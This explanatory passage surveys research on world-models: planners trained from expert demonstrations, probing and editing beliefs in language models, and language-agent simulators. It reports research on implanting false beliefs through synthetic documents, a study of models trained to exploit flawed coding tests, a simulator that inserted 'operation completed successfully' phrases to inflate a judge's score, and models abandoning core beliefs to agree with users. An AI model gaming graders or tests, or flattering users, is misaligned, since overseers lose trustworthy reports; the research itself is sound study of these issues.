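Here T is the true transition function. A model can fit the recordings by learning T^π, which depends on the expert's choices and therefore on the expert's goal. Such a model contains no reward and is designed to be separate from the goal, but its predictions partly describe what someone with the expert's goal would do, so a planner can't rely on them when the goal changes.

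Nam and colleagues looked for this effect by keeping the state fixed, giving a model up to nine alternative actions, and measuring how much its internal activity changed. In all four environments, the activity changed less in regions where the experts behaved predictably. For example, in Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, experts who are far from the block nearly always head towards it. As they acknowledge, a smaller change doesn't prove that the model's predictions are wrong.

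### Familiar moves in new combinations

Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four existing environments to test the predictions in use. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must lay the block across the target outline to form a plus sign. The new tasks combined positions, angles and actions in unusual ways, but statistical checks confirmed that each was individually familiar from the expert recordings.

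All the models learned from the experts' recordings of the original tasks. The same search procedure then used each model to reach a state 25 steps ahead in a recording of the original or the new task. The table gives the success rates of three models that learned from images and, in the last column, one that received the true positions and angles instead.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given the true state |
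|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Insert a peg (original) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Avoid the peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% | 92.0% |
| Extract the peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 84.7% to 27.3% when the task changed from pushing the block to avoiding it, although avoiding it only requires moving across open space. A model with access to the true state learned from the same experts and succeeded every time (last column), so their recordings contained enough information about how the agent moves. LeWorldModel's failure therefore probably came mostly from how it encodes images. The experts' goal also affects the encoder, because it determines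 which scenes appear in the recordings. An image that combines familiar positions in a new way can be unlike any the encoder has processed.

The Sensorimotor World Model did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T. It resembles LeWorldModel but, like Sobal and colleagues' model, is trained so that the action between successive latent states can be inferred from them. This requirement may have preserved information about the agent's own movements. It didn't help on Stack-T, where the Sensorimotor World Model did worse than LeWorldModel.

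Tasks that involve handling an object were harder even for the model given the true state. Its success rate fell from 74% for inserting a peg to under 17% for extracting one. On Stack-T, its error in predicting the next five steps was 476 times as large as on Push-T. The ratio is that large partly because the error on Push-T was tiny, but the success rate fell too. Nam and colleagues trained no models on the new tasks for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the experts' goals and how much from the tasks being harder.

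Recording every combination of states and actions would fix the problem, but there are far too many. Nam and colleagues propose a condition under which a model could do without most of them. Suppose an agent and a block can each be in 10 places, and the agent has four moves. That makes 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 combinations. While the two aren't touching, the block stays where it is, and the agent's next position depends only on its own position and move, which have 40 combinations. A model that learns this rule separately can predict all the combinations without contact, even if the recordings include only a few of them.

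The theorem assumes that each part of the next state depends on a small set of inputs, and the rule may differ between situations such as free movement and contact. If the recordings cover all the relevant values of each set, and training finds the correct rules for them, the model also predicts correctly when those values appear in new overall combinations. If the error in part k is at most εₖ, the total error is at most √(Σ εₖ²).

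This is a condition for success, not a training method, and Nam and colleagues didn't test it. It also doesn't help a model trained on recordings of experts who always do the same thing. In the example with the line, the recordings never show a move to the left, so they don't cover even the small set of combinations of position and move. The recorded actions still need some variety. Random movement is one source, and in Sobal and colleagues' tests the planner learned reasonably well from it.

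### Replacing the search with a quick mapping

A designer who already has a world-model may still want to avoid the slow search. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, kept LeWorldModel's encoder fixed and trained a small network to choose actions directly. The usual planner refines 300 candidate plans over 30 rounds, with five predictions per candidate, so it makes 45,000 predictions each time it plans. The small network takes the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and returns one action.

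It learns from the same demonstrations as the world-model. Training picks a moment t and a later moment t + k, up to 50 steps ahead, and reduces

‖g(zₜ, zₜ₊ₖ, k) − aₜ‖²

where g is the network and aₜ is the action the demonstrator took. This takes about 20 minutes per environment on one graphics processor. Each decision then takes 100 to 130 times less computing time than with the search. The table shows success rates over 200 test episodes.

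| Task | Quick mapping | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room navigation | 100% | 84.0% |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Moving a cube | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reaching with an arm | 99.7% | 70.3% |

In a smaller test of 50 episodes, search did slightly better on Push-T, with 89.3% success against 84.7% for the mapping. The best search settings reached 90% but took about 35 times the computing time. Distance to the goal affected the mapping most on Push-T, where its success fell from 94% for goals 5 steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this drop to the long chains of contact with the block.

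One reason a quick mapping could beat a search through the model's predictions is that the mapping processes a new image after every action, while the planner carried out 25 actions before checking the result. In a 50-step episode, the mapping therefore uses 50 images and the planner uses two. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of candidate plans and search rounds, but not the number of actions between checks. A planner that checked more often might have succeeded more often, but it would also have been even slower.

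The mapping succeeded because it learned from demonstrators who had already found good routes. In an earlier version, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to identify the action between two successive latent states, which it did almost perfectly. They then drew a straight line from the starting latent state to the goal and had the network supply the actions along it. This reached at most 48% of the goals in Two-Room, even with corrections from the world-model, because the route has to bend through the doorway.

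The mapping uses the encoder but not the model's predictions. It is in effect a form of the goal-conditioned behaviour cloning that Sobal and colleagues tested, with the number of remaining steps as an extra input. In their experiments, behaviour cloning worked well with plenty of good data but reached only 8% of its goals when no recording showed the agent going through the door. Nguyen and colleagues tested only goals like those in the demonstrations, so their results show only that an agent can do without a planner when its goals are familiar and the environment hasn't changed. If someone blocks the doorway, a planner can use a corrected world-model at once, but the correction has no effect on the mapping, which needs new demonstrations.

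Other designs use the model more while still avoiding most of the search. *LePlanner* (2026) trains a controller on a frozen world-model without imitating expert actions, so a designer might be able to retrain the controller after a correction without new demonstrations. *LeFlow* (2026) learns from recordings to propose whole sequences of latent states, then checks them by running them through the original world-model.

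Keeping the planner for unusual cases needn't take much computing. If an agent used the mapping for 99% of its decisions and a search that takes 100 times as long for the other 1%, its average decision would take about twice as long as with the mapping alone. Recognizing which decisions need the search is difficult. A check like the one in *LeFlow* could catch some bad proposals, but only if the world-model predicts well in situations the demonstrators avoided, and Nam and colleagues found many models unreliable there.

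## Language models: finding a belief and changing it

A language model also learns from recordings, in the form of text, but it has no separate world-model or planner built in. Most of its training rewards it only for predicting the next *token*, a word, part of a word or other symbol. It might still form explicit beliefs, stored representations that it uses for many different answers. This is hard to check in a chatbot trained on much of the internet, so researchers began with small worlds where they knew every fact.

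### A board that no one described

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of squares, without the board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games don't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

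The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks that use Othello-GPT's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported the opposite colour. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions and counted the mismatches. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. The impossible boards are stronger evidence because the training games contained nothing like them. The network seems to apply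 the same rule for legal moves to whatever board its activity represents.

This is a limited test of correcting one fact. Altering one disc changed the predicted moves that depended on it, but the edit concerned only the current position and affected a single prediction. It did not change the rules of the game, which the network stores in its weights.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, did badly in these experiments and was wrong about at least 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe does work if it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, instead of black from white. An inspector who looks for a belief in the wrong terms can therefore miss it.

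### Directions through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world-model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it has no information about the board.

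They proposed two stricter tests for a consistent map. The *compression* test checks whether a system accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same street corner. The *distinction* test checks whether it accepts some continuations after one route that it rejects after another route to a different corner.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence of directions began with the origin and destination. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks. All three proposed a legal next turn nearly every time, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity in over 90% of cases. But the shortest-route network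 scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression, and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

In the last test, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows how often the whole ride stayed legal and reached its destination.

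| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In this test, the network faced a 1% chance of an unwanted turn at each step, although Quanta Magazine described the test as blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes in the training data average roughly 40 turns, so about a third of rides would have included at least one detour. About a third of rides failed, so a single wrong turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the rides that had one.

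The random-walk network seems to have recovered the street map, although Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in its internal activity. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy and, for 89% of the legal moves they tested, recover which intersection came next. The network also used these representations. When the researchers changed the encoded position to a different corner next to the destination, the network usually made the correct turn from the new corner.

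They also found what they call a *goal compass*, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When they set it to a direction they chose, the taxi headed that way. So a network trained only to predict turns had developed a map and a representation of its goal, and they could change the goal without damaging the map. This is close to the design that Shakey's engineers built by hand.

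The remaining failures came mostly from the network losing track of its position. It encodes thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. Forced detours produce rides that are already long but still far from their destination, which almost never appeared in the training data. The signal for the true intersection then weakens, and the pattern for another can replace it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success in a severe detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so a weak position signal doesn't explain every failure.

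The 2024 conclusion still seems right for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other, although both had a goal compass. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Varied data produced the better world-model, as it did for the planners that learned from recorded behaviour.

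### Orbits without forces

Even an accurate representation may be useful for only one task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Anyone who had worked out Newton's law from the orbits would find this easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

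The network did badly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five sets of solar systems, and they got five different formulas. In one set, the force seemed to depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Networks trained on Othello had a similar weakness. On new tasks, they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. A network later trained to draw the board often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Its original training had rewarded only predicting moves, so, as with MuZero, keeping other details brought little benefit. The taxi network also has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns, but it has an accurate map as well. The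 grouping even helps when the network mistakes one intersection for another, because a turn that is legal at the wrong one is then usually legal at the right one.

The orbit result also depends on how the researchers set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that symbols 3,000 and 3,001 stand for neighboring values. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse through all the earlier positions and continue along it, much as Johannes Kepler did.

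To get Newton's version, they had to restrict the network to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ · Δt²

where aₜ is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the third. With a long history, a network can do without the acceleration by fitting a curve. With only the last few positions, it has much more reason to compute the force, and Liu and colleagues found that it did. Both networks predict orbits, but only the second has learned something it could apply to a new problem about forces.

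### One direction for each fact

Othello and Manhattan involve no hidden chance, so the right belief is always a single board or street corner. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether transformers also represent uncertainty. It trained a transformer on the output of a small random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of that output would update its belief state, the probability it assigns to each hidden state, after every symbol. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. A linear map from the trained network's activity closely reproduced this fractal. Belief states are enough for optimal action, but nothing in the training required the network to represent them in a form that a linear map could read.

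*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends this to data generated by several independent processes at once. With five processes of three hidden states each, a joint belief covers 3⁵ = 243 combinations and takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. Five separate beliefs take two numbers each, or ten in total. The trained transformers used approximately the smaller representation, and they represented each process along its own set of directions, at right angles to the others.

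Under Nayebi's result, an agent could encode weather and traffic in a single number, which would make them hard to correct separately. If they instead have perpendicular directions, someone can shift the network's activity along the weather direction without affecting what it represents about traffic. However, the processes in this experiment were independent, while most facts about the world are not, so changing one fact should change others.

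### Moving the Eiffel Tower

If someone wants a language model to answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, several of its other answers have to change, and some have to stay the same.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| How far is it from the Colosseum? | about two hours by plane | a short taxi ride |
| What language do most people nearby speak? | French | Italian |
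| Which sights are within walking distance? | the Trocadéro, Les Invalides | sights in Rome |
| Which currency do visitors pay in? | euros | euros |
| Whose company built it? | Gustave Eiffel's | Gustave Eiffel's |

This is easy in a database with one entry for the tower's location. A route planner would look up the new city and recalculate the journey, and the local language would follow from the entry for Rome. Even then, the edit doesn't determine which sights are nearby, since that depends on where in Rome the tower stands, and the tower's role in the 1889 World's Fair in Paris no longer makes sense.

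Language models have no such entry. Some editing methods therefore look for the weights that link "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" and overwrite them directly. A toy memory with a single layer shows the difficulty. Suppose the layer's weights W turn a list of numbers k, which stands for the tower, into a list v, which stands for Paris. The smallest change that makes the layer give v*, for Rome, is

W′ = W + (v* − v) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

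For any other input m, the edit moves the output by (v* − v) multiplied by (k · m) / ‖k‖², which measures how much m overlaps with k. The edit therefore spreads to similar inputs, which aren't necessarily the ones whose answers should logically change. If a question about the language spoken around the tower produces an input with an overlap of 0.1, the output moves only a tenth of the way from Paris to Rome, and the answer will probably still be French. If a question about Notre-Dame has an overlap of 0.6, the model may place the cathedral in Rome too.

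Early tests of editing mainly checked whether a model gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of whether the model also updated facts that follow from the edited one, and found that prominent editing methods often failed it. Later work on real models fits the toy example fairly well. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates success in updating a consequence to whether learning it would change the weights in similar ways to learning the edited fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes to correlations in a model's internal representations. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge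 Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

### Forty thousand documents about one fact

A slower method, *synthetic document finetuning*, is to train the model on text written as if the fact were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents for each false fact, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on the mixture. They compared this method with direct editing and with a prompt that asserted the fact as persuasively as possible.

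They measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways:

- *Generality:* whether the fact influences tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness:* whether it survives when a prompt warns the model that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
- *Internal representation:* whether probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones classify it as true.

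Direct editing did poorly on almost everything. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned the fact when challenged. After training on the synthetic documents, the models used most of the facts in the indirect tasks and kept them when presented with the arguments. Asking a model trained this way to reason for longer made little difference.

The results depended heavily on how plausible the planted fact was. The researchers tested 24 false facts, ranging from invented events set after the model's training data ended to obvious falsehoods. One obvious falsehood was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used the cube when it solved physics problems, but it identified the false law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Stricter probes, built to separate planted falsehoods from truths,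 could detect most of the false facts. They failed on all the invented events set after the training data ended and on three of the five set before.

Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents was a main reason the facts generalized, so the model may have learned some of the consequences directly from the documents instead of inferring them. Other effects were surprisingly far-reaching. The false law of gravity even changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find distant planets. Correcting a single fact took a training run on 80,000 documents, whereas closing a door in the maze takes changing two entries.

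Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to do this training once instead of repeating it for each new fact. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked slot before each document. Afterwards, they put new facts in the slot. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model's internal activity also showed little sign that it was treating the statements as false.

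A slot like this is probably the closest thing in a language model to Shakey's REPLACE command, since someone can swap one belief for another without changing the weights. But it is less reliable than an entry in a table. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and they held up less well under pressure than facts implanted by their own training run. The model also tended to attribute recent events to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger reduced this with further training that penalized any mention of the prompt, but they acknowledge that training against their own measure makes that measure less trustworthy.

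An implanted belief can pass the usual tests of belief and still fail to guide later learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented exploiting flawed coding tests as acceptable. The model endorsed this view even when challenged. But when later training taught it to exploit such tests, it behaved worse in unrelated situations than a model that had never been trained on the documents. A short statement in the training prompt that such exploitation was acceptable prevented the problem. The documents did steer later learning when they introduced a new association, so the difficulty seems to be overriding an old one.

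### What would make it a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief requires anything in particular inside the system. On the *interpretationist* view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if the assumption that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside instead and propose four requirements for an internal representation:

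- *Accuracy:* it is right about many things, at least where the system should have the information.
- *Coherence:* what it represents as true or likely fits together.
- *Uniformity:* it takes the same form across different subjects.
- *Use:* it guides what the system does.

The four requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use can each be met to a degree. Othello-GPT's representation of the board does well on accuracy and use, as does the representation of position in the random-walk taxi network, at least on ordinary rides. Uniformity is harder to establish because each network deals with only one subject. The orbit network of 2025 has nothing that qualifies as a belief about forces. The implanted baking temperature meets the requirement of use, and the model maintains it under most challenges. Although the temperature is false, one planted error doesn't disqualify it because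 accuracy concerns the representation as a whole. The implanted law of gravity fails on coherence because the same model both applied and rejected it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put the interpretationist view to a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 separate outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula was

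logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and βⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

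Some of the prompts in effect test whether a model's decisions change correctly when its goal changes. Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease. If missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, testing is worthwhile above a probability of 1/(2 + 1), or 33%, so the model should say no to testing. If missing a case is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20% and the model should say yes, although its belief is the same. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decisions close to the correct thresholds, whether the prompt described them as probabilities, costs or bets. Weaker models often used different thresholds for equivalent descriptions, and many required a higher probability before they would bet.

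These results don't show that the network stores the belief separately. As with the theorem about either-or goals, a system can behave as if it used one number without storing that number anywhere. In some cases the belief may not exist until the model starts to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Correcting such a belief might require changing the reasoning as well as the weights.

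What a model says in conversation is a less reliable guide to its beliefs than its decisions are. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect central beliefs, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that the Earth is round. They drew on W. V. Quine's web of belief, in which central beliefs are so connected to others that giving them up would disturb the whole web. The researchers offered the models no evidence and instead appealed to friendship or questioned whether a language model can know anything. Some models eventually accepted the argument that friends should trust each other and agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some models available in February 2026 held out longer than earlier ones, but the researchers still found conversations in which models gave up or suspended these beliefs.

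It isn't clear that these models changed their beliefs. Adams and Dickinson could interpret a rat's lever presses because they knew it was hungry and had controlled which food it disliked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and that in a conversation its statements are also its only actions. A model might say "Barcelona" because it has a new belief about Spain or because it tends to agree with the user. A model that can act would give better evidence. If it agrees that Barcelona is the capital but still sends a letter for the Spanish government to Madrid, the conversation has probably changed only what it says.

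## Language agents with a separate simulator

If a designer can't easily correct the beliefs in a language model's weights, they can store the agent's knowledge of its environment elsewhere, such as in a second language model, a program or a page of notes. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba built a second language model to hold this knowledge. The team also trained a single model both to predict its environment and to act in it, and tested the two designs on some of the same benchmarks.

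### Predicting what a computer will show

Qwen-AgentWorld predicts text. An agent types a command, taps a button or sends a query to a search engine, and the model predicts what comes back:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The observations so far are o₁ to oₜ, the actions are a₁ to aₜ, and c is a written description of the environment. The model covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. For environments with a screen, it predicts a text description of what the screen shows.

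Anyone can read and edit the description c. In one example, c describes a computer with 41 GB of free disk space, and an added instruction lowers this to 2 GB. The instruction also specifies that a large software package should download normally, then fail to unpack because the disk is full. So the example shows that the simulator can accept a correction, but not that it can work out the consequences. The model's general knowledge of installers is still in its weights rather than in c.

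Training has three stages:

1. *Continual pre-training.* The model learns to predict the next token in records of agents at work, and in texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Turns in which a tool merely repeats its input get little weight.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model learns from 7,094 examples to reason about what an action will do before it predicts the result.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model makes predictions and receives a score for each. A language model acting as judge supplies 90% of the score by grading format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Code that checks for correct answers supplies the other 10%.

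During the third stage, the model began to put phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised the judge's grade without making the predictions more accurate. Training a world-model on a reward can therefore distort its predictions, even when the reward is meant to measure accuracy. The Qwen Team countered this partly with the code checks, which such phrases can't influence.

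On a test of 2,170 real observations, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 before the training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On search engines it scored only 37.8, probably because much of what the web contains is unpredictable.

### Practising inside the simulator

In the two-model design, as with Dreamer, an agent uses the world-model as a simulator to train its policy, then works in the real environment without it. Correcting the simulator therefore doesn't affect the agent until it trains again.

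The Qwen Team generated 4,000 simulated environments for everyday digital work, such as sorting email and scheduling. After practising in them with a specially trained simulator, an agent with 35 billion parameters improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on the Claw-Eval benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the agent gained little, scoring 66.7 and 47.8.

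In tests of using software tools, even the trained simulator worked better with detailed instructions. These summarized each environment's hidden state and listed faults to introduce, such as failed requests and incomplete results. Without the instructions, practice in the simulator lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon from 32.4 to 31.5. With them, the score rose to 36.1. On another benchmark, MCPMark, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them.

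For web research, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts existed nowhere else. Its score on WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after it practised in these worlds, while an agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

The Qwen Team had told the simulator to keep full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent with the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real results often contained enough information. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a simulated search engine is better than a real one, since only the simulated one was designed to train this skill. It also covers only the first 60 training steps.

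Designing the course required putting information about the task into the simulator. The search simulator holds the answer the agent is looking for, so that it can avoid revealing that answer. Dreamer 4, by contrast, keeps the current task out of its world model. The Qwen simulator is separate from the agent's policy but not fully from its goal, though changing the goal requires only new instructions.

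### One model that predicts and acts

For the single-model design, the Qwen Team further trained a 35-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning on prediction alone, without having it use tools or carry out tasks. The model then scored higher on all seven agent benchmarks. For example, its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, which tests the use of software functions.

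One task was to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would work out where to send a message before checking the recipient. It kept adjusting the delivery settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the address to the list of valid recipients, and passed.

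In turns where the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after training. If errors were independent, five predictions in a row would all be right 29% of the time, up from 17%. This accuracy may be enough to avoid a bad next step, but not to plan far ahead.

The two designs share three benchmarks. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

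| Benchmark | Practice in a separate simulator | Training one model to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 → 69.7 | 53.6 → 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 → 55.0 | 39.8 → 49.4 |
| WideSearch | 34.0 → 50.3 | 33.4 → 46.2 |

These figures aren't a fair comparison. On Claw-Eval and QwenClawBench, the agent that practised in the simulator started from a stronger model, so it finished higher but gained less. WideSearch comes closest to a fair comparison because both agents started from the same model. The agent that used the simulator gained more there, but it had practised searching, while the other had only practised predicting. The simulator in the Claw tests also had 397 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as either agent.

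The single-model result also lacks a useful control. The Qwen Team compared the trained model with its starting point, but not with a copy given the same amount of training on another kind of reasoning, so part of the gain could come from extra reasoning practice on any subject. The designs could also be combined by training a model to predict and then having it practise in a simulator, but the team reports no such test.

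### Predicting before every attempt

An agent that can predict results may still act without predicting them. *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent that designs molecules to predict the results of each test beforehand. The agent proposes one molecule at a time and writes down the values it expects for five properties, such as how hard the molecule is to make. An evaluator then returns the real values.

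Li and colleagues argue against a separate world model, saying that the dynamics of large problems with many discrete options are hard to model explicitly and that a separate module "may introduce extra coordination overhead". They didn't build a version with a separate module or measure the overhead, so their argument is a reason to try their design but not evidence of how a separate module would perform.

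Their ablations, which add or remove one component at a time, do test whether prediction helps. Each system could test 3,000 molecules. The table gives the score of the best molecule from each run, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation. All the systems use the language model Qwen3-8B except the one in the last row, which uses a model four times as large.

| System | Without prediction | With prediction |
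|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a time | 4.088 ± 0.201 | 4.150 ± 0.231 |
| Tools and repeated attempts | 4.071 ± 0.106 | 4.329 ± 0.092 |
| Full system, with reinforcement learning | not tested | 4.385 ± 0.130 |
| Qwen3-32B, without tools | 4.172 ± 0.171 | not tested |

Prediction clearly helped the agent that could use tools and revise its proposals. For the simpler agent, the difference was well within the variation between runs, and for an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, prediction slightly lowered the score. This is probably because an agent benefits from comparing a prediction with the result only if it gets another attempt. The further gain from reinforcement learning was also small compared with the variation between runs.

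The full system's reward for each test combines the quality of the molecule with the accuracy of the prediction:

r = (1 − α) · score + α · (1 − prediction error)

If α is 0.5, a molecule with a score of 0.8 and a prediction error of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.7, while a worse molecule with a score of 0.7 and an error of 0.1 gets 0.8. The training can therefore favour molecules that are easy to predict over better ones. Li and colleagues reduce this effect by ignoring the prediction reward when they choose which molecules to keep. A designer could avoid the conflict by using separate modules, training the world-model for accuracy and the policy for quality.

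### Rules written as a program

A language model can also write the world-model as code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a game's rules in English and records of five randomly played games. It then writes a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the result of each move, what each player can see, and the rewards.

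Each recorded move becomes a test in which the program receives the position and move, and its output must match what happened. If a test fails, the error message goes back to Gemini, which revises the code, up to 500 requests. A search procedure then uses the finished program to play, with 1,000 simulations per move.

For a small example, take a game in which players remove stones from a pile in turn and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program might contain this rule:

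```python
def apply_action(stones, take):
    most = 3
    if take < 1 or take > min(most, stones):
        raise ValueError("illegal move")
    return stones - take
```

When players may take up to three stones, a player wins by always leaving a multiple of four. Suppose the records show that nobody may take more than two. Someone changes the 3 to a 2, and the search now finds that a player should leave a multiple of three.

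| Stones in the pile | Winning move with a limit of 3 | Winning move with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | take 3 | take 2 |
| 10 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 9 | take 1 | none |
| 8 | none | take 2 |
| 7 | take 3 | take 1 |

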